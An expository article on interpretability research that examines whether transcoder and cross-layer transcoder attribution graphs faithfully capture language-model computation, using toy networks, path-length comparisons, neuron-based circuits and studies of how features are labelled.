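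For illustration, let λ = 1 and *b* = 2. On *p* the sum is 3, the feature's activity is 1, and the outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first entry is lowered to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature receives a sum of 2.9, so if it acts alone the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph for *p* would show one feature responding to a familiar pattern, although the network takes three unrelated steps. The label "memorised example" would be correct for the feature but would misdescribe how the network computes its outputs.

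Olah says that a transcoder can invent such a feature only if its training data contains a repeated example and its training rewards sparsity. A faithful transcoder needs three active features on *p*, but a transcoder with the datapoint feature needs only one. Olah varied how often *p* appeared and the size of the penalty on each active feature, and the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised, by a measure he calls crude. This makes sense because the datapoint feature reduces the total penalty by an amount that depends on both.

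Language models' training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. Models very likely memorise some of them, as Olah notes, and a datapoint feature is then the right description. But a graph with such a feature doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

### Matching how outputs respond to inputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if one changed each input slightly. Near *p*, and with the invented values above, the tables for the first three entries are

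$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network's table has zeros off the diagonal because each output depends on only one input. In the transcoder's table, every output depends on all three inputs. Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two at *p* because they give the same answer there, but their Jacobians differ.

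"Jacobian matching" adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive for a large model, so Olah compares their effects on random directions *v*, which gives the same result on average:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

where *K* is a constant. In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three entries remained slightly distorted.

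Olah is cautious about going further because a transcoder might satisfy the new term with features that have large weights and very negative biases. These could affect the Jacobian a lot while being too weakly active to add much to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal for a real model. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain one strong direction for the active feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing, which a good transcoder should probably leave out.

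Some evidence from a real model suggests that the mismatch is large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the Jacobians of MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with those of per-layer transcoders and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Nearly all of that similarity came from "neuron features", whose encoders and decoders each closely match those of one MLP neuron. The other features alone reached only about 0.05 and varied more between training runs.

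A score below 1 isn't necessarily a failure, for the reason Olah gives, and the comparison covers only small changes to the input. But if the other features captured real steps in the computation, they would probably account for more of how the MLP responds to its input.

### A language model with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories, a task between computing absolute values and modeling general text. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is exactly the form that a transcoder assumes.

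A transcoder trained on the middle layer had 8,192 features, with eight active per token, so a perfect solution was available. Its normalised reconstruction error was 0.01. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and that of the most similar transcoder feature was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

The transcoder's average score of 0.709 is well above chance, which by a rough estimate is about 0.24 for unrelated random vectors of this size. It is also much higher than the 0.465 of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as support for transcoders. But the transcoder reproduced 99% of the variation in the output without closely recovering the vectors that make it up. The average gives rarely used neurons as much weight as common ones, while reconstruction error depends mostly on the common ones, so the transcoder may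 have scored higher than 0.709 on the neurons that matter most.

### A two-step computation turned into one step

These experiments involve one layer at a time, but the Dallas question is about a chain across layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network that has to take two steps to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1. The expression is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*.

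The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in the first layer compare the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, then *e* = ReLU(1) = 1 and *f* = ReLU(−3) = 0. Each pair contributes 1 to the total if its members differ and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the second layer then combines the results:

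$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| Inputs | How many of the 16 | *e* + *f* + *g* + *h* | *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could cut the connection between the first layer's results and the second layer. The network then failed, which shows that it computes intermediate results and uses them.

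They trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but no second-layer feature was active on any input. Eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs. Four of them were each active on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, such as *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four were active when one of the XORs was false and removed the values that should have been zero. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Its graph would show the answer coming directly from features that read the inputs, with no contribution from the intermediate results.

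A PLT trained on the same network recovered the correct chain. Its second-layer feature read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and was active only on the four true inputs. A PLT can't write to the second layer's output from a first-layer feature, so it needs an active feature in the second layer. This doesn't guarantee a correct chain, because the residual stream still contains the original inputs at the second layer. The PLT's second-layer features could have read them directly and skipped the intermediate results.

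When Lange and colleagues published their study online, one reader objected that the toy model would be more convincing if the CLT gave wrong answers on some inputs. The training data covered all 16 binary inputs, so testing this would mean trying other values. In an idealised version of the lookup table, one feature might recognise the input (1, −1, 1, −1) by computing (*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*)/4, with a threshold that excludes the other 15 inputs. If *a* drops to 0.5, the network gives *e* = 0.5, *g* = 1 and *i* = 0.5, but the lookup feature gives 3.5/4 = 0.875 for all three.

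Lange agreed that the test was interesting but disagreed that faithfulness means giving the right answers on unfamiliar inputs. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a description of how one works would still be wrong about the other. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting behaviour but less suitable for deciding whether Haiku infers Texas as a step towards answering Austin, because that question is about the steps.

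Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and asked whether it mattered that the CLT missed the second step. Lange answered that a one-layer CLT can reconstruct everything perfectly but can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is meant to reveal how the network solved the task.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

CLTs are designed to write to later layers because several consecutive layers may build up the same feature together. A PLT has to represent that feature again at each layer, while a CLT can represent it once. But a CLT may fail to distinguish this case from a real chain, because in both cases an early feature predicts what later layers will add. The training loss has no term for whether a later layer merely strengthens an earlier result or turns it into something new.

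The sparsity penalty can then favour the shortcut. On a true input, a CLT that copied the network's steps would have three active features, one for each XOR and one for the AND, whereas the lookup table needs only one. On the other 12 inputs, the trained CLT had two or three active features, so its solution wasn't obviously the sparsest available.

Once an early feature is active, giving it more decoder vectors costs little. If the CLT uses a TopK rule, which limits the number of active features, extra decoders are free. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does charge for the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but it treats them as one long vector. *Cross-Layer TopK* writes this length as

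$$\left\|\left[w^{\ell\to\ell};\, w^{\ell\to\ell+1};\, \dots;\, w^{\ell\to L}\right]\right\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} \|w^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2}$$

If a feature writes to nine layers with strength 1 in each, the combined vector has length √9 = 3, a third of the sum of the nine separate lengths. For features that are already strongly active, the tanh further reduces the increase in the penalty.

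Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers is penalized nine times as much as writing to one, but they had not tried this. A reader reported doing so with CLTs for Qwen 3 and seeing little difference in how many features were active at each layer. This informal remark, made without published results, is some evidence against the idea that the combined length is the main cause. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out long shortcuts and training would take much less compute, but it would not have helped in the toy model, where the shortcut spans just two layers.

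### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If training penalizes extra decoders only lightly, CLTs for real models should rely heavily on early features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a PLT on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active at each. In the CLT, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the PLT the numbers were similar at every layer. Both were trained with all layers jointly, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

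The pattern is weaker in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base could distribute a fixed number of active features across 36 layers. The early layers received more than their reconstruction error would suggest, including 13.8 at layer 3, which the paper attributes to the decoders Lange and colleagues describe, which add little to the sparsity count. Yet the number peaked at 14.36 in layer 16, and the JumpReLU version peaked at the same layer. The last layer received only 0.90, partly because features from earlier layers already reconstructed its output. A CLT of this kind therefore doesn't put all its features in the first layer, and it keeps many where an intermediate result would probably be. These counts don't show how many of those features represent real intermediate steps.

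In a second test, Lange and colleagues measured where the influence in attribution graphs comes from. They traced several dozen prompts through Gemma-2-2B with an existing CLT and an existing set of PLTs. The prompts included memorised passages, text written for the test and ordinary internet text. For each graph, they added up the positive arrows from features in the first layer, then from the first two layers, and so on. The total grew steadily through the model with the PLTs, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

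The theory predicts this result, but other explanations are possible. The CLT and the PLTs came from different projects, so they may have differed in more than their decoders. Features that read from the first two layers may also correctly represent information that Gemma computes early and reinforces later. In that case, most of the influence in even a faithful CLT graph would start early.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* directly examined the decoders of two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but the evidence isn't strong, because a feature that several layers really do build together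 also wouldn't closely match any single neuron.

The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a short software licence found in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale", and the other promotes present-tense verbs. The first group receives input from features for software licences and for "and/or", and has some direct connections from words in the MIT licence itself. Lange and colleagues interpret this as general knowledge of grammar and context, with a small correction for the memorised text.

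The CLT graph suggests a simpler process that looks like pure memorisation. It also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active at the commas in this list of verbs, but their inputs come mostly from features in the first two layers that identify particular words or are active on almost everything.

The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb features in the CLT, so they checked whether those features were specific to the licence. They tested them on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and none of those without. When the researchers pushed the features' activity in the opposite direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and doing the same on a made-up licence produced a similar change. The features therefore affect Gemma's output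 outside the memorised passage, though they missed 9 of the 20 lists.

One reader questioned whether the example showed anything more than a CLT missing one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that this was the point of the study, because the sparsity loss encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that his group was working on more cases. The omission might therefore be systematic, but one example can't show that it is. A CLT with a small dictionary, or one that was badly trained, could miss the same feature even if the sparsity loss didn't favour shortcuts.

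The disagreement doesn't show that the PLT is right either. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma might really use a shallow lookup here, and that the intermediate structure might exist only in the PLT. They call their evidence for the real models "preliminary". Olah's network gives a specific reason not to trust PLTs by default, since his transcoder covered a single layer and still learned a step that the network didn't have.

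### Many explanations for one small network

Lange and colleagues designed their network themselves, so they could tell that their CLT was wrong. A network that has learned its own solution may not have a single correct description to compare with. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check almost every possibility.

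One of their networks learned a single XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The researchers wanted to know which version the network used and which neurons carried it out.

They went through every possible sub-network and found 85 that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each one, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate that fitted all its activations. They found about 536 ways on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

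They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. An assignment of results to neurons passed if changing the neurons affected the answer just as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm would. Both algorithms had assignments that passed, 159 in total. Passing this strict intervention test therefore did not show which algorithm the network was using, even though the network had only six hidden neurons.

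When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of sub-network interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These totals somewhat exaggerate the variety, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, and adding an unneeded connection to a working sub-network can produce another.

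It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks, but they also have to learn far more. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but that part was about as small as the toy networks.

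An attribution graph is also more constrained than an arbitrary sub-network, since it has to account for the model's activations at every layer. Labeling the features is closer to what Méloux and colleagues studied, because people assign meanings to units and check that they fit, and more than one set of meanings may fit. Méloux and colleagues note that this needn't matter if an explanation is useful for prediction or control. But it does matter for the Dallas prompt if the model infers Texas under one acceptable explanation and combines two associations under another.

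Both transcoder failures erred towards memorisation. Olah's transcoder added a memorised unit that the original model did not have, and the CLT of Lange and colleagues reduced a real chain to a lookup. A Dallas graph with no "Texas" box would therefore have been only weak evidence that Haiku skips Texas. The "Texas" box in the published diagram is slightly stronger evidence of a real step than it would otherwise be, because it appeared despite a training objective that can favour leaving it out. The difference is small because neither experiment tested how often a transcoder includes an intermediate step that the original model does not use.

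## The same prompt traced with different replacement models

Researchers have no known steps to check Haiku's graph against, but they can trace the same prompt several times using a CLT, a set of PLTs, or the model's own neurons. If the step from Dallas to Texas belongs to the original model, each trace should contain some set of units that carries information about Texas and contributes to the answer. These units may differ between traces because one dictionary may split a feature that another keeps whole.

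Agreement between replacement models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two transcoders has a 10% chance of producing a false "Texas" step. If their errors are independent, both will produce it 1% of the time. If a shared training objective causes the error, both may produce it nearly 10% of the time, and the second graph adds almost no evidence. CLTs and PLTs may share errors because they learn from the same MLP inputs and outputs, their training discourages having many active features, and their graphs copy attention patterns from the original model. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since a step may be missing from a graph only because the replacement model has no feature for it.

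*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared pairs of transcoders that imitated the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and differed only in their random starting values. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Of the 262,000 features in each transcoder, about 21,000 recurred under a TopK rule and 67,000 under JumpReLU. Most features therefore depended on the random start, although the threshold is strict and two features with the same role could fail it.

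The recurring features aren't all equally trustworthy. In the JumpReLU transcoders, only about 13,000 features matched a single neuron, so at least 54,000 of the recurring ones did not. These may represent something real that the model spreads over many neurons, or the training rule may have produced the same artefact in both runs. The study doesn't explain them, and more runs with the same rule would not show which explanation is right.

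### Path lengths in CLT and PLT graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from CLTs and PLTs of equal size, 10 million features each, for their research model 18L. One of their measures was the average length of a path from an input token to the output, counted in arrows and weighted by strength. With the rescaled arrows $\hat{A}$ used for the replacement score, this amounts to

$$\text{average length} = \frac{\sum_k k \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} (\hat{A}^k)_{\text{out},\,e}}{\sum_k \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} (\hat{A}^k)_{\text{out},\,e}}$$

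where $\hat{A}^k$ contains the strengths of all paths with exactly *k* arrows. In the invented graph used earlier to explain the scores, the shortcut from the token through "Dallas" to "Austin" has two arrows, and the chain that also passes through "Texas" has three. Both have strength 0.24, so the average length is 2.5.

For a prompt with an analogy between capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter paths one of the CLT's main advantages because they leave a reader fewer links to interpret.

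Much of the reduction comes from collapsing "amplification", where similar features activate one another in sequence. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a path of length 7 that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces them with features at layer 1, so the reader doesn't have to recognise and group seven near-duplicates. The trace is also sturdier, because the PLT path breaks if the Copenhagen feature is missing at just one of those layers.

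The CLT graph also leaves out an interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appears in the PLT graph. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The loop is between concepts, since every arrow still leads to a later layer: Copenhagen features strengthen Denmark features, which strengthen Copenhagen features in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that if 18L itself works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. This is uncertain because they saw the loop in a PLT graph, and PLTs can also be wrong.

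The PLT's version has some support. A PLT feature can write only to its own layer, so a run of active Copenhagen features suggests that several MLPs add something about Copenhagen. The run is weaker evidence about what caused each addition. The fifth feature might be responding to the fourth, or the MLP it imitates might be responding to something else in the residual stream that correlates with the fourth feature.

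### Steps in a graph and steps in reasoning

The number of arrows in a graph doesn't measure the number of steps in the model's reasoning. Seven Copenhagen features in a row involve no inference. If a PLT needed three "Dallas" features in sequence where the invented graph has one, both paths would gain two arrows and the average length would rise from 2.5 to 4.5 without any additional inference.

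The average can also be too low because, like the replacement score, it gives less weight to long paths, which lose more influence to error nodes. A more serious problem is that a CLT path may be short because the CLT skips an intermediate result and has an early feature write the answer directly, as the toy model of Lange and colleagues illustrated.

Counting changes of content, such as from Copenhagen to Denmark, seems better, but the count depends on the labels. Someone who labels seven features "Copenhagen" could miss that one of them responds to capital cities in general, and someone who reads too much into small differences could find steps that aren't there.

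In a two-step chain, information about the city leads to the state, which leads to the answer. If the city and the country keep strengthening each other in a loop, the graph looks at least as much like association as like one-way inference. Haiku's Dallas graph comes from a CLT, so it could be missing a similar loop between Dallas and Texas. The one-way arrows in the published graph are therefore weak evidence that Haiku's computation runs only one way.

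Sometimes one can prove that an intermediate step must exist. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Imagine a unit that adds up its inputs from two numbers and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active for 1+4 and for 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same four inputs:

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Here *h* is the total input to the unit, measured relative to the threshold. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. A single such unit therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step. This holds for any transcoder.

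There is no such proof for the Dallas prompt. One unit could add up inputs from "Dallas" and "capital" and promote "Austin" only when both are present. The word "state" in the question suggests an intermediate step to a human reader, but the arithmetic doesn't require one.

### Graphs made from neurons

Neurons make a more independent comparison than a second transcoder, because they are part of the original model and were not trained with a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero and found that both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than the remaining neurons on all their measures.

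Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average activity. They then measured

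$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}$$

where *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, *C* is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference.

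About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's MLPs were enough for a nearly perfect score. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. Part of the improvement over earlier comparisons came from measuring each neuron's own activity instead of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the output had made the circuits about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap.

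This shows that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, at least a simple one. However, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. Their method also holds attention patterns fixed when it estimates effects, so, like an attribution graph, it misses effects that occur through changes in those patterns.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested neurons and transcoders on 30 prompts with the same number of active units per token. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The neurons' earlier results were poor partly because deleting the weaker neurons gives bad predictions without the trained linear map described above.

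The two kinds of graph turn out to overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counted the neuron features (those that each match one neuron) two-thirds of the way through each model, in the sparser Gemma Scope transcoders:

| Model | Features that match one neuron | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
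| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

These features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active so often that they make up a large share of the feature nodes in attribution graphs. In graphs for Gemma 3 4B, before heavy pruning, they accounted for 25% of the feature nodes in the early layers, 39% in the middle layers and 60% in the late layers.

A neuron graph and a transcoder graph may therefore agree in the late layers because they contain nearly the same units. Such overlap would mean that the transcoder has found real parts of the model, but also that the second graph provides less independent confirmation. In the Dallas diagram, this would apply most to features that promote the word "Austin". An intermediate result such as "Texas" probably sits in earlier layers, where fewer features match neurons and agreement would be stronger evidence.

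Addition is a good example of agreement. Earlier work had traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 neurons in one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found 87 features in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the residual stream as those neurons, 63 of them closely aligned with the neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 features lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered it to 23.6%. The study used the neuron results to choose the features, so it didn't discover the mechanism independently, but the two descriptions cover much of the same computation.

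The choice of replacement model can determine whether a labelled box appears in a graph. Asked to translate the Russian word "красное", Gemma 3 4B predicts "red". The study traced this prompt using neurons, Gemma Scope features and TopK transcoder features. At layer 22, three relevant neurons were active, but none was specific to "red". One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to "red" and similar-sounding words such as "ted". The Gemma Scope graph had features that matched these neurons and kept some of the same ambiguity. The TopK transcoder graph had several features whose strongest examples were all the word "red".

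A reader of the TopK graph would draw a box labelled "red", while a reader of the neuron graph would have to infer the concept from the combination. The study treats the cleaner features as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix, but leaves open how far the model itself represents them. The same uncertainty applies to the "Texas" box in Haiku's graph, which has no general Texas feature. A fair test of the Dallas chain must check whether some group of units does the same job in every graph, without requiring it to be the same single feature.

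### The Dallas prompt in open-weight models

Ameisen and colleagues compared path lengths on 18L. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, but they can run it on open-weight models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free software library, provides PLTs for Gemma-2-2B and two CLTs, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. It includes annotated graphs for Gemma and a tutorial that replicates findings from Lindsey and colleagues, and it can be used in a browser through Neuronpedia. Anyone can therefore trace the Dallas prompt through Gemma with three different replacement models and the same pruning settings. This is a cleaner test than comparing graphs from different underlying models, because those graphs could differ due to the models themselves.

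The strongest evidence that part of the chain recurs comes from a study of neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated Lindsey and colleagues' city–state–capital task on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons that encode specific steps, including the step from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. They didn't use a transcoder, so the step can't be an artifact of transcoder training.

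This makes a Texas step in Haiku more plausible, but it isn't a measurement of Haiku. The description "maps a city to its state" is also a human label, and people can misread neurons as well as features. The Dallas–Austin graph that OpenMOSS made for Qwen3-1.7B is also only indirect evidence about Haiku.

There is less reason to expect other parts of Haiku's diagram to recur. The direct arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" might reflect sentences common in Haiku's training data, and a model trained on other text could lack it while still inferring Texas. The "say a capital" box depends partly on how people grouped the features by hand.

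Whether a graph has a clear box for the state also depends on whether the dictionary has suitable features, which depends in part on how it was trained. *fmxcoders* studies crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers jointly. In ordinary crosscoders, just one or two layers drove the average feature, and such features mostly picked up surface patterns such as digits. Features that drew on several layers more evenly tended to detect concepts, including US states and cities. A revised design, tested on four models including Gemma-2-2B, produced 3 to 13 times as many features with a coherent meaning. These figures don't apply directly to attribution graphs, which use transcoders, but they show that two dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly in how many features have a coherent meaning.

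## Tests of whether features do what their labels say

If a unit sat between "Dallas" and "Austin" in every graph of a model, it would probably be real, but that wouldn't show that it represents Texas. A person or another language model chooses the label, and someone reading the graph usually sees little else about the unit.

### How features get their labels

Researchers label a feature mainly from the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. The viewer that Ameisen and colleagues built also shows the tokens the feature suppresses and a sample of passages where it is less active.

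Nobody can read the evidence for 30 million features, so a language model often writes the labels. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) gave 40 short passages for each feature to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote an explanation of what the passages had in common. They took four passages from each of ten levels of the feature's activity and highlighted the active tokens.

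The passages show what a feature responds to, while the promoted tokens show part of what it causes, and the two can differ. For example, a feature might be active on text about Texan courts and raise the probability of words like "statute". The label "Texas" would describe its response fairly well, but anyone who expected it to raise the probability of "Austin" would be wrong. The landmarks feature in the Dallas diagram's "say Austin" box could be named for what it responds to or for what it promotes.

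The list of promoted tokens is also least informative in the middle layers, where a "Texas" step would probably be. The list covers only a feature's direct effect on the output, and features in those layers may act mainly through later features.

### Two-digit addition

Checking a label completely requires knowing how active the feature is on every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary text but easy for two-digit addition. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with *a* and *b* between 0 and 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one square per prompt. Each plot completely describes what the feature responds to within this set of prompts. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits of the two numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots.

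Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows several rough calculations running in parallel, whereas the method taught in school is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. One path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Others estimate from the numbers' approximate sizes that the sum is near 92. Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues had already described a similar "bag of heuristics" after studying a model's neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues also show how the heuristics connect, including through features that work like entries in a lookup table.

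One of these lookup features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Before seeing its plot, the researchers had labelled it a feature for sums ending in 5, based on what came after the points where it was active in ordinary text.

The mistake is easy to make because the wrong label fits every passage that activates the feature. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. But a real "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active on 17 + 28 and 32 + 43. If the lookup feature were active on every 6-and-9 pair in either order and on nothing else, it would be active on 200 of the 10,000 prompts, whereas 1,000 of them have a sum ending in 5. The label would therefore be wrong on 800 prompts. The feature is inactive on all 800, so a person who reads only passages that activate it would never see them.

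The wrong label also describes the feature's effect as if it were what the feature responds to. The feature directly promotes answers that end in 5, so "sum ends in 5" is a reasonable description of what it causes. As a description of what the feature responds to, the label puts the feature one step too late in the calculation. Someone relying on the label would think the model had already found the last digit, when the feature is part of how the model finds it.

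The researchers made other mistakes of this kind. They had trouble telling apart features that estimate size at different levels of precision, and they couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to a few particular numbers or those numbers were just common in their text.

Ameisen and colleagues infer that labels are probably much worse in ordinary language, where nobody can list all the inputs. Their example is the many gradations of refusal features. They suspect that broad names like "harmful request" cover features with distinct jobs at different depths. They didn't measure this, but their arithmetic results strongly support it. Arithmetic has exact categories and the researchers knew the right answers, yet their labels were wrong in ways that changed the order of the steps.

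Even perfect labels might not show which algorithm a model uses. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how a model represents numbers and found directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Projecting onto those directions preserved much of the model's performance on addition. Their account is broadly compatible with the heuristics but divides the computation into different parts, and Ameisen and colleagues say their own division isn't guaranteed to be the simplest.

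### Predicting when a feature is active

Outside arithmetic, researchers have to test labels on samples of text. In a "detection" test, a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In a "fuzzing" test, it predicts whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones on which the feature is active. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on either test when half of the examples are correct.

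A low score could mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separated these possibilities by testing features without labels. They showed a person four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked which was the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 sparse-autoencoder features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the four passages came from the feature's strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

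Most of these features therefore have a pattern that people can recognise. However, those people were the researchers, and they only had to find one unrelated passage among five. Telling "Texas" from "the American South" would be much harder. Paulo and Belrose also ran a version where all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones up to 51% of the time. If each feature stood for a single thing that is either present or absent, the model should have been right close to 20% of the time, by chance. The meaning of many features therefore seems to change with how strongly they activate.

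In separate work, the same two researchers tried a more demanding test. They predicted each feature's activity from its label and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the labels captured what the features do, the model would work almost as well as before. They describe the results as mostly negative.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how often labels fail and why. They collected labels from three language models for all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers then sorted the features with a purpose-built program.

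| Judgement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels describe the feature well | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| The labels miss a pattern, or the feature divides a concept arbitrarily | 5% | 9% | 9% |

On these figures, a better labeller would not help much, because most of the failures come from the features. But the percentages are much less reliable than the number of features suggests. Each expert gave a final category by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the other 16,000 or more. Kim and colleagues compared both sets of judgements with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set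 contains many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on ordinary features.

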